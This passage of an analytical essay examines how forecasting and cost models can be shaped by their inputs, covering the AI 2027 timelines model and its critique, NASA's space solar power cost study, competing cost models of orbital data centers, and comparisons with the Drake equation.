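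The definition of the event matters almost as much. Three of the steps, on running costs, robots and chips, are included because the event requires AI that is cheap, abundant and able to do physical work. Without them, the same table gives 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right to include these steps, because considering only the algorithms would have missed real obstacles to the event they had defined. But readers who remember "less than 1%" as the chance of very capable AI are mistaken, because that figure includes these extra requirements.

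### The AI 2027 timelines model

A dispute in 2025 was about the structure of a model rather than its list of steps. *AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a human. One version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. It started from 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability each to ordinary exponential growth and to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

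A physicist who writes as titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The main objection was to the superexponential curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time, the doublings add up like this:

months for *n* doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1

The answer never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within four years, whatever the starting point. The table applies both curves to the two main forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder, which were 1.5 months and 10 years of human work. It leaves out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

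| Time horizon at the start | Doubling time | Months until 1.5 months of work | Months until 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Constant | 45 | 73 |
| 15 minutes | Shrinking by 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Constant | 206 | 234 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Shrinking by 10% | 45 | 45 |

On the superexponential curve, making AI's present ability 60 billion times smaller delays the 1.5-month threshold by only about 15 months. A Reddit user whom titotal cites ran the project's own simulation with the same starting value. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. In the original version, the forecasters had given the 10% figure no uncertainty.

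METR's record had only 11 data points, too few to show which curve was right. When titotal fitted two curves to it, each with three adjustable numbers, they matched the past almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months by then. Six curves, each with an argument about which data to trust, gave arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never.

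Some of the details look like tuning, whatever the intention. The forecasters had argued that AI companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this supported superexponential growth. They dropped the argument after titotal showed that the shorter delays, if anything, implied slower growth. Their preferred version of the model appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates they had set by judgment. A graph on the project's website left out the two oldest AI systems, whose results would have made the curve fit worse. The forecasters said those systems' time horizons were too short to be meaningful.

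Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied with his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph did not represent their model closely, and promised to correct it. But they defended their approach, arguing that nobody has data on some of the most important factors, such as how much AI will speed up AI research, and that leaving those factors out is also an assumption. They considered their model the least bad one, and an updated version still gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* judged the critique valuable but in places too insistent that every curve match past data.

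Lifland wrote that he had tried not to choose parameters to support his existing beliefs, but "of course probably implicitly did to some extent". This is tuning without fraud, and he was unusually candid about it. He also reported that the modelling had changed his own forecast and that Kokotajlo had moved to a later date largely because of it, which would not have happened if the two had simply built a model to match a fixed opinion. Even so, a reader who already knew the authors' opinions should have treated the model as only partly independent evidence for those opinions.

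The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", a similar milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that disagreement over superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions". They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and found it somewhat encouraging that two other methods gave similar dates.

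Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

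The new forecasts are close to the original scenario, but that doesn't justify the 2025 curve, because a model can give the right date for a bad reason. Progress was also much faster than this model's successor predicted. The November forecasts depend heavily on a single estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### NASA's estimate for solar power from space

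Advocates of space-based solar power accused NASA of slanting a model against them. In *Space-Based Solar Power*, a study for NASA, Rodgers, Gertsen and colleagues (2024) estimated the lifetime cost of two designs, each delivering 2 gigawatts from 2050. The cost works out to $0.61 per kilowatt-hour for one design and $1.59 for the other, 12 to 80 times the $0.02 to $0.05 that renewable and nuclear power on the ground should cost by then. Launches make up 71% of the cost of the cheaper design, because twelve of every thirteen rockets carry only the fuel to move the hardware from low orbit to its much higher final orbit.

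They then changed the inputs one at a time. No single change made either design competitive, and even free launches would not have been enough. Changing six inputs together cut the cheaper design's cost from $0.61 to $0.04. The table shows how each change alone affects that design's cost, and what support NASA gave for the better value.

| Input | Baseline | Favorable value | Cost falls by | Support for the favorable value |
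|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to high orbit | Refuelled rockets | Electric thrusters | 63% | Satellites have done it for over a decade |
| Price per launch | $100 million | $50 million | 36% | Past trend suggests about $60 million in 2040 |
| Hardware lifetime | 10 years | 15 years | 26% | Already standard in that orbit |
| Solar cell efficiency | 35% | 50% | 25% | Achieved in laboratories |
| First repair and disposal craft | $1 billion and $500 million | $100 million and $50 million | Up to 25% | Commercial repair craft at $75 million to $750 million |
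| Cost of each panel module when output doubles | Falls to 75% | Falls to 70% | About 10% | Some industries do better, but 80 to 82% is most common |

The last row's saving also includes faster learning for the repair and disposal craft. Together, the six changes cut the cost by a factor of about 15, which averages only 1.6 per change. The study's opening summary gives $0.03 instead of $0.04 and omits the better solar cells from its list of changes. It also describes the other design as competitive at $0.08, although that is well above the range for ground-based alternatives.

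John Mankins, who led an earlier NASA study in the 1990s, told SpaceNews that the assumptions were "the worst possible of the worst possible cases from years ago". He has a stake, since NASA based the cheaper design on one of his. In The Space Review, he pointed out that every change NASA tested made the system cheaper, whereas a normal study starts from a middle case and tests changes in both directions. The National Space Society's *NSS Congratulates NASA on the Distribution of the OTPS Space Solar Power Report* also found critical gaps in the economics. Freethink's *NASA lays out the path to space-based solar power* notes that NASA assumed a launch price of $1,000 per kilogram, before a 15% discount, while the European Space Agency used $300 to $500 and SpaceX hoped for a cost of $200. An opinion piece from the American Foreign Policy Council (2024) accused NASA of trying to "cook the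 books".

The evidence doesn't support that last charge. NASA published its inputs, named the ones that mattered and showed how to reverse its conclusion, none of which would help someone trying to hide a result. But Mankins is right about several inputs. Satellites in that orbit already last 15 years and use electric thrusters to get there. NASA also compared space hardware using today's solar cells with the projected cost of ground power in 2050, so it allowed for decades of progress in the ground technologies but not in the cells. It justified this by saying that advances in cells are hard to predict more than a few years ahead.

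But the baseline was also optimistic about launch, operation and manufacturing. It assumed that each refuelling rocket would fly 100 times, which NASA described as four times the state of practice, and that the system would largely run itself. The first panel module costs $1 million, and the cheaper design needs 1.46 million of them. If each doubling of output cuts the cost of a module to 75% of its previous level, the last one costs about $2,800. NASA also tested a faster decline, but not a slower one. At the more common rate of 80%, the last module would cost about $10,400.

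A fairer baseline would probably not have changed the verdict. If the savings from electric thrusters and a 15-year lifetime can be multiplied together, the cheaper design costs about $0.17 per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the top of the range for ground-based power. Launch prices, which the critics complained about most, would then matter much less, because the fuel launches would no longer be needed. To get from $0.17 to $0.04, the system would also need most of the remaining improvements, including solar cells with 50% efficiency, which had so far been achieved only in the laboratory.

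Later papers have used the same study in different ways. *Wireless Energy Transfer for Space Applications* (2026), a review, repeats the baseline costs and warns that they depend heavily on the assumptions. *Assess Space-Based Solar Power in European-Scale Power System Decarbonization* (2025) puts NASA's two designs into a model of Europe's power system and applies improvements projected for 2050, which lower the cost.

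## Data centers in orbit: why cost models of the same project disagree

At least half a dozen cost models of orbital data centers have appeared since late 2025, whereas NASA's critics had a single study to argue about. The modelers chose their inputs separately, so comparing the models shows which inputs make their estimates differ.

The main argument for putting data centers in orbit is electricity. Satellites that follow the line between day and night are in sunlight almost all the time, and Forethought estimates that a solar panel there yields three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The owner also avoids waiting for a grid connection, but must launch everything, shed heat without air or water, and do without technicians to replace broken chips.

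SpaceX, which owns both its rockets and the AI company xAI, plans a swarm of separate satellites like those of its Starlink internet service. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites carrying Google's own chips in tight clusters, at most about a kilometer apart, because laser links carry more data over short distances. Starcloud, a startup, launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia chip in 2025. Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* puts its expected operating life at about 11 months. Starcloud eventually plans to assemble a single structure from modules of roughly 40 megawatts each, and *Do Orbital Data Centers Make Sense?* describes a 4-gigawatt version with 16 square kilometers of solar panels. Forethought considered Starcloud's published costs too optimistic, but said the company might have engineering ideas that outsiders had missed.

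### Turyshev's condition

Turyshev reduces the question of cost to one inequality, in dollars per kilowatt of computing power:

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

L is the cost of launching a kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the satellite's mass in kilograms per kilowatt. C_link is the cost of communications with the ground, and C_ops is the cost of operations over the satellite's life. The total must not exceed C_ground, the cost of equivalent infrastructure on the ground, which Turyshev puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Dividing that range by 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and leaving out links and operations for now, gives his limit of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for L + B.

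This limit covers both building and launching the spacecraft, so the break-even launch price is lower. *The $200/kg Threshold*, an independent model, allows $8 million per megawatt for building the spacecraft, or $200 per kilogram at Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt. That leaves between $50 and $800 per kilogram for the launch. Subtracting a fixed construction cost turns a fourfold range in the ground cost into a sixteenfold range in the break-even launch price.

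The low end of that range looks more realistic for an ordinary building. New Space Economy cites a forecast by the property firm JLL that an average data center shell will cost $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, excluding land, computers and much of the fitting-out that AI requires. A ground cost of $11,300 per kilowatt leaves about $83 per kilogram for launch, still before subtracting the cost of links and operations.

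Turyshev adds the condition that the satellites' links must be able to carry the data a task exchanges with the ground for each unit of energy it uses. Sorting satellite photographs in orbit easily meets this condition because it reduces the amount of data sent down. A service for users on the ground may fail it even if it passes the test on cost.

### The models side by side

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space manufacturing company Varda, built an online calculator for the cost of a gigawatt in orbit. *Orbital Compute* describes an early version that gave $31.2 billion, compared with $14.8 billion on the ground. By July 2026 the figures had risen to $51.1 billion and $15.9 billion, according to TechTarget. The newest estimate comes from a later paper by Turyshev, which finds orbit 19 to 29% more expensive than the ground even if launches cost only $100 per kilogram, as the journalist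 Andy Tomaswick reports in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (2026).

| Model | Author's interest | What it compares | Main inputs | Cost of orbit relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, November 2025 | Builds the chips and is testing satellites | Launching a power supply, against buying power | $200 per kg | A quarter to 13 times |
| Turyshev, May 2026 | Works at a NASA laboratory | Infrastructure | $3,360 per kg, 40 kg per kW | Too high at today's launch price |
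| Forethought, May 2026 | Studies the effects of AI | Everything, including chips, over five years | $100 per kg | 5% cheaper |
| McCalip, early version | Works for a space company | Everything except chips | $1,000 per kg, 22 kg per kW | 2.1 times |
| McCalip, July 2026 | Works for a space company | Everything except chips | Revised version of the same calculator | 3.2 times |
| BCG | Advises companies | One gigawatt | $1,500 per kg today, 20 kg per kW | 2.5 to 3 times today, 1.5 times in a decade |
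| Bain & Company, 2026 | Advises companies | 100 megawatts, with equal chip costs | Launch, satellite and operating costs today | 1.5 times |
| Turyshev's later paper, as Tomaswick reports it | Works at a NASA laboratory | Cost of each completed calculation | $100 per kg, new chips every four years | 1.19 to 1.29 times |

The authors' interests don't predict their answers very well. McCalip works for a space company, yet his calculator is among the least favorable to orbit. Google is testing satellites, but Corio, its head of data center energy, told an audience to "explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial", according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*.

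Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different years. Forethought's middle case and Turyshev's later paper assume that launches have become cheap, while Bain's 50% premium and McCalip's ratios are based on launch prices before that drop. Estimates of today's launch price also differ. Forethought and BCG put it at about $1,500 per kilogram, while Turyshev uses $3,360, the price a customer pays for a dedicated Falcon 9.

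### What a kilowatt weighs

Launch cost is the price per kilogram multiplied by the mass, and the models also differ on mass. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) adopts Elon Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion, which the paper calls modest beside the cost of a data center on the ground. But it also lists two generations of Starlink satellites, one of 800 kilograms with 40 kilowatts of solar power and one of 2,000 kilograms with 100 kilowatts. Even without racks of AI chips, both weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, twice Musk's figure.

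Forethought's figure for satellite mass follows from two of its other figures. In its middle case, each kilogram of radiator sheds about 360 watts, so a kilowatt of computing needs 2.8 kilograms of radiator. Forethought says the radiator makes up 8% of the satellite's mass, so the whole satellite has a mass of about 35 kilograms per kilowatt.

| Mass assumption | kg per kW | Launching 1 GW at $1,500 per kg | Launching 1 GW at $100 per kg |
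|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10 | $15 billion | $1.0 billion |
| BCG | 20 | $30 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Forethought, middle case | 35 | $53 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Turyshev, May 2026 | 40 | $60 billion | $4.0 billion |
| *The $200/kg Threshold*, heaviest design | 78 | $116 billion | $7.8 billion |

At today's launch price, the disagreement about mass changes the estimated cost by about $100 billion per gigawatt. At $100 per kilogram, it changes the estimate by less than $7 billion, but that is still nearly four times the cost difference between orbit and the ground in Forethought's middle case.

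### Whether to count the chips

Both kinds of data center need the same chips, which cost $25.6 billion per gigawatt in Forethought's model. Including chips leaves the dollar difference between the two costs unchanged but brings their ratio closer to 1. McCalip's calculator leaves chips out, as do the figures in The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), which are $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. The table adds Forethought's chip cost to the models that omit chips and removes it from Forethought's own results.

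| Model | Orbit ÷ ground, without chips | Orbit ÷ ground, with chips |
|---|---|---|
| The Futurum Group | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| McCalip, July 2026 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| McCalip, early version | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Forethought, launch at $250 per kg | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Forethought, launch at $100 per kg | 0.84 | 0.95 |

McCalip's July ratio of 3.2 looks far worse than Forethought's 1.3 at $250 per kilogram, but more than half of the difference disappears once both models count the chips. Counting the chips also shrinks orbit's advantage when orbit is the cheaper option. Forethought's middle case saves 16% on infrastructure but 5% on the total, so an advocate and a skeptic could truthfully cite different savings for the same case.

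Much of the gap between Bain's and BCG's estimates could also come from a difference in scope, if Bain's ratio includes chips and BCG's does not. Forethought estimates that a data center on the ground with grid power costs $37.6 billion over five years, of which $12.0 billion is for things other than chips. If a data center in orbit costs 50% more in total, as Bain estimates, and the chips cost the same, everything else must cost 2.6 times as much, which is within BCG's range of 2.5 to 3.

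Google's paper has the narrowest scope, since it compares only the cost of power and leaves out the cost of building the satellite. At a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, its most favorable satellite costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year to launch, according to the blog post *Orbital AI Data Centers* (2026). At the same price, the heaviest satellite in the comparison would cost about $135,000 per kilowatt per year, or 45 to 237 times what American data centers pay for power. Google's method can therefore produce Corio's "up to 100 times", but only for power, at an old launch price and with a satellite that would be a poor choice for a data center.

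### How often a Starship flies

Forethought calculates what a launch would cost SpaceX, which is lower than the price SpaceX would charge a customer. It assumes that a booster costs $60 million to build and a ship, the upper stage, $30 million. To get the cost per kilogram, it divides each build cost by the vehicle's number of flights, adds the cost of operations and repairs, and divides the result by the payload. The last column shows the total cost of a gigawatt in orbit if only the launch cost changes from Forethought's middle case, which assumes a mass of 35 kilograms per kilowatt.

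| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Operations and repairs per flight | Payload, tonnes | Launch cost per kg | Orbit, $ billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $5 million | 200 | $475 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 1 | $5 million | 180 | $228 | 41.2 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 million | 150 | $93 | 34.7 |
| 25 | 25 | $4 million | 150 | $51 | 32.6 |
| 50 | 50 | $3 million | 150 | $32 | 31.7 |
| 100 | 100 | $2 million | 150 | $19 | 31.1 |

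The launch cost falls by a factor of 25 from top to bottom, but most of the saving comes early: the first ten flights of each vehicle cut the cost of a gigawatt by $18.4 billion, and the next ninety cut it by only another $3.6 billion. With these inputs, orbit costs the same as the cheapest ground option when launch costs about $137 per kilogram, which a Starship reaches after roughly six flights of both stages. SpaceX's most-used Falcon booster has flown about 33 times and a typical one about 15, so six flights is a modest target for the booster. It is a harder target for the ship, which must survive reentry from orbit at more than 1,400°C. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem for Starship.

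The cost of repairs could matter as much as the number of flights. If heat shield work raised the cost of operations and repairs from $5 million to $20 million per flight, a Starship that flew ten times would cost $193 per kilogram instead of $93, and a data center in orbit would cost more than one on the ground. The table's lower rows also assume that operations and repairs cost less as SpaceX gains experience. If they stayed at $5 million per flight, a hundred flights would lower the launch cost only to $39 per kilogram. With a 150-tonne payload, fuel and ground operations keep the launch cost from falling below about $13 per kilogram.

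On these figures, orbit costs less for SpaceX than for anyone who has to buy a launch from it. If launches cost SpaceX $100 per kilogram and it charges customers $200, the extra $100 adds $4.8 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. Orbit would then be 5% cheaper than the ground for SpaceX but 8% more expensive for Starcloud. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only provider of cheap heavy launches for several years, with little pressure to pass the savings on.

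### Break-even prices for power alone

Some of the most quoted break-even launch prices refer to electricity, not to whole data centers. Forethought compares the cost of supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years in orbit and on the ground. The break-even launch price is the cost on the ground, minus the cost of the solar array, divided by the array's mass. Forethought uses two arrays and two ground systems, which give four answers:

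| Array in orbit | Ground solar with gas backup, $5,590 per kW | Ground solar with batteries only, $20,307 per kW |
|---|---|---|
| Like Starlink's: 17.6 kg and $1,198 per kW | $250 per kg | $1,088 per kg |
| Lighter design: 8.4 kg and $752 per kW | $574 per kg | $2,320 per kg |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest and exceeds today's $1,500. Someone who chose the lighter array and the battery-only system could truthfully say that solar power is already cheaper in orbit. But an operator on the ground who can get a gas turbine has no reason to pay nearly four times as much for batteries. Forethought therefore prefers the $250 figure. It gives about $50 for competing with the cheapest power sources on the ground, which need no storage of their own if they can draw on the grid.

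Whole data centers need cheaper launches than the $250 figure suggests, since the rocket also has to carry computers, radiators and structure. Forethought puts the break-even price at around $100, and *The $200/kg Threshold* puts it at roughly $50 to $150 for most uses. ForkLog describes a more optimistic analysis, in which satellites in high orbits match the cost of data centers on the ground at launch prices of $500 to $1,000. At a launch price of $100, the satellites cost $6 to $9 per watt, against $12 on the ground. This result is closer to Forethought's than it looks. Without chips, Forethought's middle case comes to $9.40 per watt in orbit, slightly above that range, and $11.20 on the ground.

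### Two verdicts at $100 per kilogram

Forethought and Turyshev's later paper conflict more directly, because both assume launches at $100 per kilogram. In Forethought's middle case, the five-year cost per gigawatt is $35.0 billion in orbit. On the ground, it is $36.8 billion with solar power and gas backup, $37.6 billion with grid power and $42.5 billion with solar power and batteries. Tomaswick reports that Turyshev finds orbit 19 to 29% more expensive than the ground at current electricity prices. The two cost the same only when electricity costs about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what industrial data centers pay in Texas.

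The article is a summary, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It describes a data rate of 149 gigabits per minute as more than seven times a limit of 2 gigabits per second, but 149 gigabits per minute is only about 2.5 gigabits per second. Its cost figures are more consistent. A gigawatt running for five years uses about 44 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $3.5 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $11.0 billion at 25 cents. If that $7.5 billion difference closes a gap of 19 to 29%, the ground data center must cost between $26 billion and $39 billion in total. Forethought's figures for gas backup and grid power both fall within that range, so Turyshev is probably counting chips as well, and a difference in scope can't explain the conflict.

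If the orbital option cost 19 to 29% more than Forethought's grid option, it would cost $45 billion to $48 billion, at least $10 billion more than Forethought estimates. Several inputs could explain the difference.

**Building the satellites.** Launching 35 kilograms per kilowatt at $100 per kilogram accounts for $3.5 billion of Forethought's orbital cost for a gigawatt. Subtracting chips and an allowance for failures as well leaves about $3.3 billion for solar panels, radiators, thrusters, structure and everything else on the satellites. *The $200/kg Threshold* allows $8 billion for a gigawatt, and McCalip's early version allows $9.0 billion. One reader objected that Forethought's price for the basic spacecraft was about a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge today. SpaceX makes far more satellites than those suppliers, but it has not yet built one to house a rack of AI chips.

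**Mass.** Tomaswick's *Should Space Data Centers Run on Solar Panels, Nuclear Reactors, or Both?* (2026) reports another of Turyshev's calculations, in which the power and cooling equipment weighs 43 tonnes per megawatt without the computers. That includes 6.5 tonnes of batteries, because in some seasons the satellites spend up to 21 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) puts the cargo needed to maintain a gigawatt at 14.5 to 24.7 tonnes a day, with the computers replaced every four years, and Tomaswick's later article gives 12,000 tonnes a year. If all of that cargo is computers, they weigh between 21 and 48 kilograms per kilowatt. Adding the 43 kilograms of power and cooling equipment brings a complete satellite to 64 to 91 kilograms per kilowatt, roughly two to two and a half times Forethought's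 35.

**Lifetime.** Forethought assumes that satellites and their chips need replacing after five years, as do chips on the ground. *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow* notes that large operators write off their equipment over six years. Its own model depends on one input, how long chips take to double the work they do per watt. If that takes three years, the model's central value, a new chip would do 3.2 times as much with the same power after five years. An operator on the ground can install that chip in the old building, while the owner of a sealed satellite has to launch a new satellite. Turyshev considers satellites with replaceable computers. Tomaswick reports that these would cut cargo by 43% compared with replacing whole spacecraft, but would cut the cost of each calculation by only 10% because the chips are so expensive.

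**Chip failures.** Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on one of Meta's clusters on the ground. After five years 38% have failed, so it adds 38% to the cost of everything except chips. Maintaining full capacity on average over the five years would take about 25% extra, and having full capacity on the last day would take 60%. Using either figure instead would change the total by no more than $1.5 billion.

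The failure rate itself has a larger effect. Meta's cluster had 419 hardware failures in 54 days among 16,384 chips. Counting all of them gives 17% a year, so the 9% must include only some. Forethought leaves replacement chips out of its comparison because it assumes equal numbers fail in orbit and on the ground. If chips in orbit failed twice as often, the operator would have to buy about $6.5 billion of extra chips, plus more satellites to carry them.

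The table changes one input at a time in Forethought's middle case.

| Change | Orbit, $ billion | Ground, $ billion | Orbit compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 36.8 | 5% cheaper |
| Electricity on the ground costs 5 cents less per kWh | 35.0 | 34.6 | 1% more expensive |
| Satellites last four years, not five | 37.4 | 36.8 | 1% more expensive |
| Chips on the ground last six years, not five | 35.0 | 32.5 | 8% more expensive |
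| Satellites weigh twice as much | 39.8 | 36.8 | 8% more expensive |
| Satellites without chips cost $8 billion, not $3.3 billion | 41.5 | 36.8 | 13% more expensive |
| Chips fail twice as often in orbit | 43.2 | 36.8 | 17% more expensive |

Any one of these changes makes orbit more expensive than the grid option, because the two costs are so close. Making the satellites both heavier and more expensive to build would raise the orbital cost to $46.3 billion, which is 23% above the grid option and in the middle of Turyshev's range. Differences in build cost and mass are therefore enough to explain the whole disagreement, but a higher failure rate combined with a smaller change in build cost would explain it equally well.

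The rows all make orbit less competitive because they are meant to explain a less favorable result, but other plausible changes favor orbit. With lighter satellites and launches at $50 per kilogram, Forethought's cost falls to $30.3 billion, 18% below the cheapest ground option. A company that can get neither a grid connection nor a gas turbine would have to compare orbit with the battery system, which costs $42.5 billion. The middle case for orbit is 18% cheaper than that.

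Electricity on the ground can also cost far more than it does in Texas. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts power from on-site gas at 20.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in one case. This estimate rises from 15.5 to 26.6 cents as the price of gas rises from about $3 to $12.75 per million British thermal units. The top of the range is above Turyshev's break-even price of 25 cents. His verdict and Forethought's could therefore both be right, one for customers with a cheap grid connection and the other for customers with none.

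### A mistake in the cooling formula

Forethought's readers found an error in its physics. A radiator in space loses heat by emitting infrared light, but it also absorbs sunlight, sunlight reflected from the Earth, and infrared light from the Earth itself. Forethought calculated the net heat lost per square meter as

P = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(A × S + σT_E⁴)

Here T is the radiator's temperature, T_E is the Earth's temperature, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, S is the strength of sunlight, and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects. F describes how much of the radiator's view the Earth fills. The radiator's white paint has an emissivity ε of 0.92, so it emits infrared light at 92% of the greatest possible rate for its temperature, and an absorptivity α of 0.09, so it absorbs 9% of sunlight.

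The last term multiplies the Earth's infrared light by α when it should use ε. Using α treats the paint as if it reflected infrared light the way it reflects sunlight, but a surface absorbs light of a given wavelength as readily as it emits it, so the paint absorbs 92% of that infrared light. One reader also pointed out that Forethought had counted both sides of the panel when calculating the heat leaving, but only one side's view of the Earth when calculating the heat arriving.

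| Version of the formula | Net heat lost at 20°C, watts per square meter |
|---|---|
| As published | 633 |
| Infrared absorption corrected | 585 |
| Both sides' view of the Earth also counted | 522 |

With both corrections, a radiator at 20°C needs about 21% more area. Forethought's least favorable orbital case uses that temperature, and radiators make up 4.5% of its cost, so the total rises by about 1%. In the middle case, radiators run at 40°C and make up only 2% of the cost. They would need 15% more area, which adds about $0.1 billion to the $35.0 billion total.

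Forethought's author accepted the point about infrared light and suggested turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun, which would more than make up for the loss. A reader replied that the warm solar panels beside the radiators would then heat them instead. A later copy of Forethought's text gives 163 to 346 watts per kilogram of radiator, down from 170 to 360 in the original. The new lower bound matches the formula with only the infrared correction.

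The assumed radiator design matters far more than either correction. Forethought calculates that if engineers could not improve on the International Space Station's 1990s design, cooling would add $3.5 billion at $100 per kilogram, which would make orbit more expensive than the ground.

The reader who questioned the view of the Earth also questioned the cost of cooling on the ground. Forethought had estimated $2.5 billion to $3.0 billion per gigawatt, but the reader cited a US National Renewable Energy Laboratory study with a figure closer to $0.7 billion. The lower figure would make the ground option $1.8 billion to $2.3 billion cheaper per gigawatt, enough to cancel orbit's advantage in the middle case.

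## How far the comparison with the Drake equation holds

A reader found the error in Forethought's cooling formula within two days of the model's publication. Nobody can correct a guess about the origin of life that quickly. Still, the two kinds of model have enough in common for the old complaint about the Drake equation to deserve a proper test. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

1. The model multiplies several inputs to get its output.
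2. Nobody has measured some of those inputs.
3. The defensible ranges of those inputs are wide enough to support opposite conclusions.
4. Therefore, the output reflects whoever chose the inputs.

The Drake equation meets all three conditions. It only multiplies its factors together, four of the seven are unmeasured, and published values give results ranging from an empty galaxy to millions of civilizations. But the conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises support, because someone who could have tuned a model may still have chosen its inputs honestly.

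### Who has drawn the comparison

The closest precedent in a space industry concerns asteroid mining. Elvis (2013), in *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?*, estimated how many asteroids near the Earth hold platinum and related metals that a company could mine at a profit. The factors are the chance that an asteroid is metallic (4%), that it is rich enough (50%), that a spacecraft can reach it cheaply (2.5%) and that the engineering works (set to 1), along with the number of asteroids more than 100 meters across (20,000):

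0.04 × 0.5 × 0.025 × 1 × 20,000 = 10 asteroids

Elvis notes that the formula has the same form as Drake's, with two fewer terms and better-known values. It also shares some of the weaknesses of Drake's. He set the engineering factor to 1 because it was too complex to evaluate, much as the Green Bank group did with the factors for life and intelligence, so his answer is an upper limit with respect to that factor.

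The answer is also very sensitive to which asteroids a spacecraft can reach. The 2.5% is the share of smaller asteroids within reach of a craft that can change its speed by 4.5 kilometers per second. Raising that limit to 5.7 increases the share to 25% and the estimate to 100 asteroids. But Elvis also reports that only 0.1% of the known asteroids above 100 meters, the size he is counting, are within reach at 4.5, which would give 0.4 asteroids. Telescopes can narrow most of this range, which is not true of the Drake equation, and better rockets can raise the limit.

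Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies Sandberg and colleagues' treatment of the Drake equation to Carlsmith's six-step forecast of an AI catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers from a survey of 42 people gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming somebody builds human-level AI. Bates's simulation gave a best estimate of 1.6%. A reader objected that averaging on a log scale, as Bates had done, is wrong for this question.

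The objection is right. If the steps vary independently, the ordinary mean of the simulated results equals the product of the averages, so it stays at 18.7%. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the risk is 0.1% or 40%. The average on a log scale is 2%, but the chance of catastrophe is about 20%. The mean is the right figure for the probability of a single event, though it is misleading when the question is whether the galaxy is empty.

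McCalip made a similar complaint about orbital data centers, without mentioning Drake. Tom's Hardware's *New calculator helps evaluate the economics of datacenters in space* reports that he thought people were doing back-of-envelope math badly and "only confirming whatever conclusion they already want."

### Sums are more forgiving than products

Cost models fit the first premise only in part, because they add as well as multiply. Forethought's orbital total has roughly this form, where 1.38 is its allowance for failed chips:

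cost = chips + 1.38 × (mass × launch cost + satellite)

The table puts the lowest and highest values from several sources into that formula. The highest satellite cost is McCalip's estimate for current Starlink satellites, reported in *Crunching the numbers*, an article about his calculator.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch cost per kg | $13 | $1,500 | 115 |
| Mass per kW | 10 kg | 78 kg | 7.8 |
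| Satellite without chips, per watt | $3.30 | $22 | 6.7 |
| **Total for 1 GW, with $25.6 billion of chips** | **$30 billion** | **$217 billion** | **7** |

If the model multiplied these three inputs, their ranges would make the answer vary by a factor of about 6,000. Because the model adds costs instead, the total varies by a factor of seven, since the operator has to buy the chips however cheap the rocket is. Without the chips, it would vary by a factor of about 40. A critic who chose the worst value for every input could make orbit look terrible, but an advocate who chose the best values could get the total down only to $30 billion.

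### Unmeasured for now, or unmeasured for good

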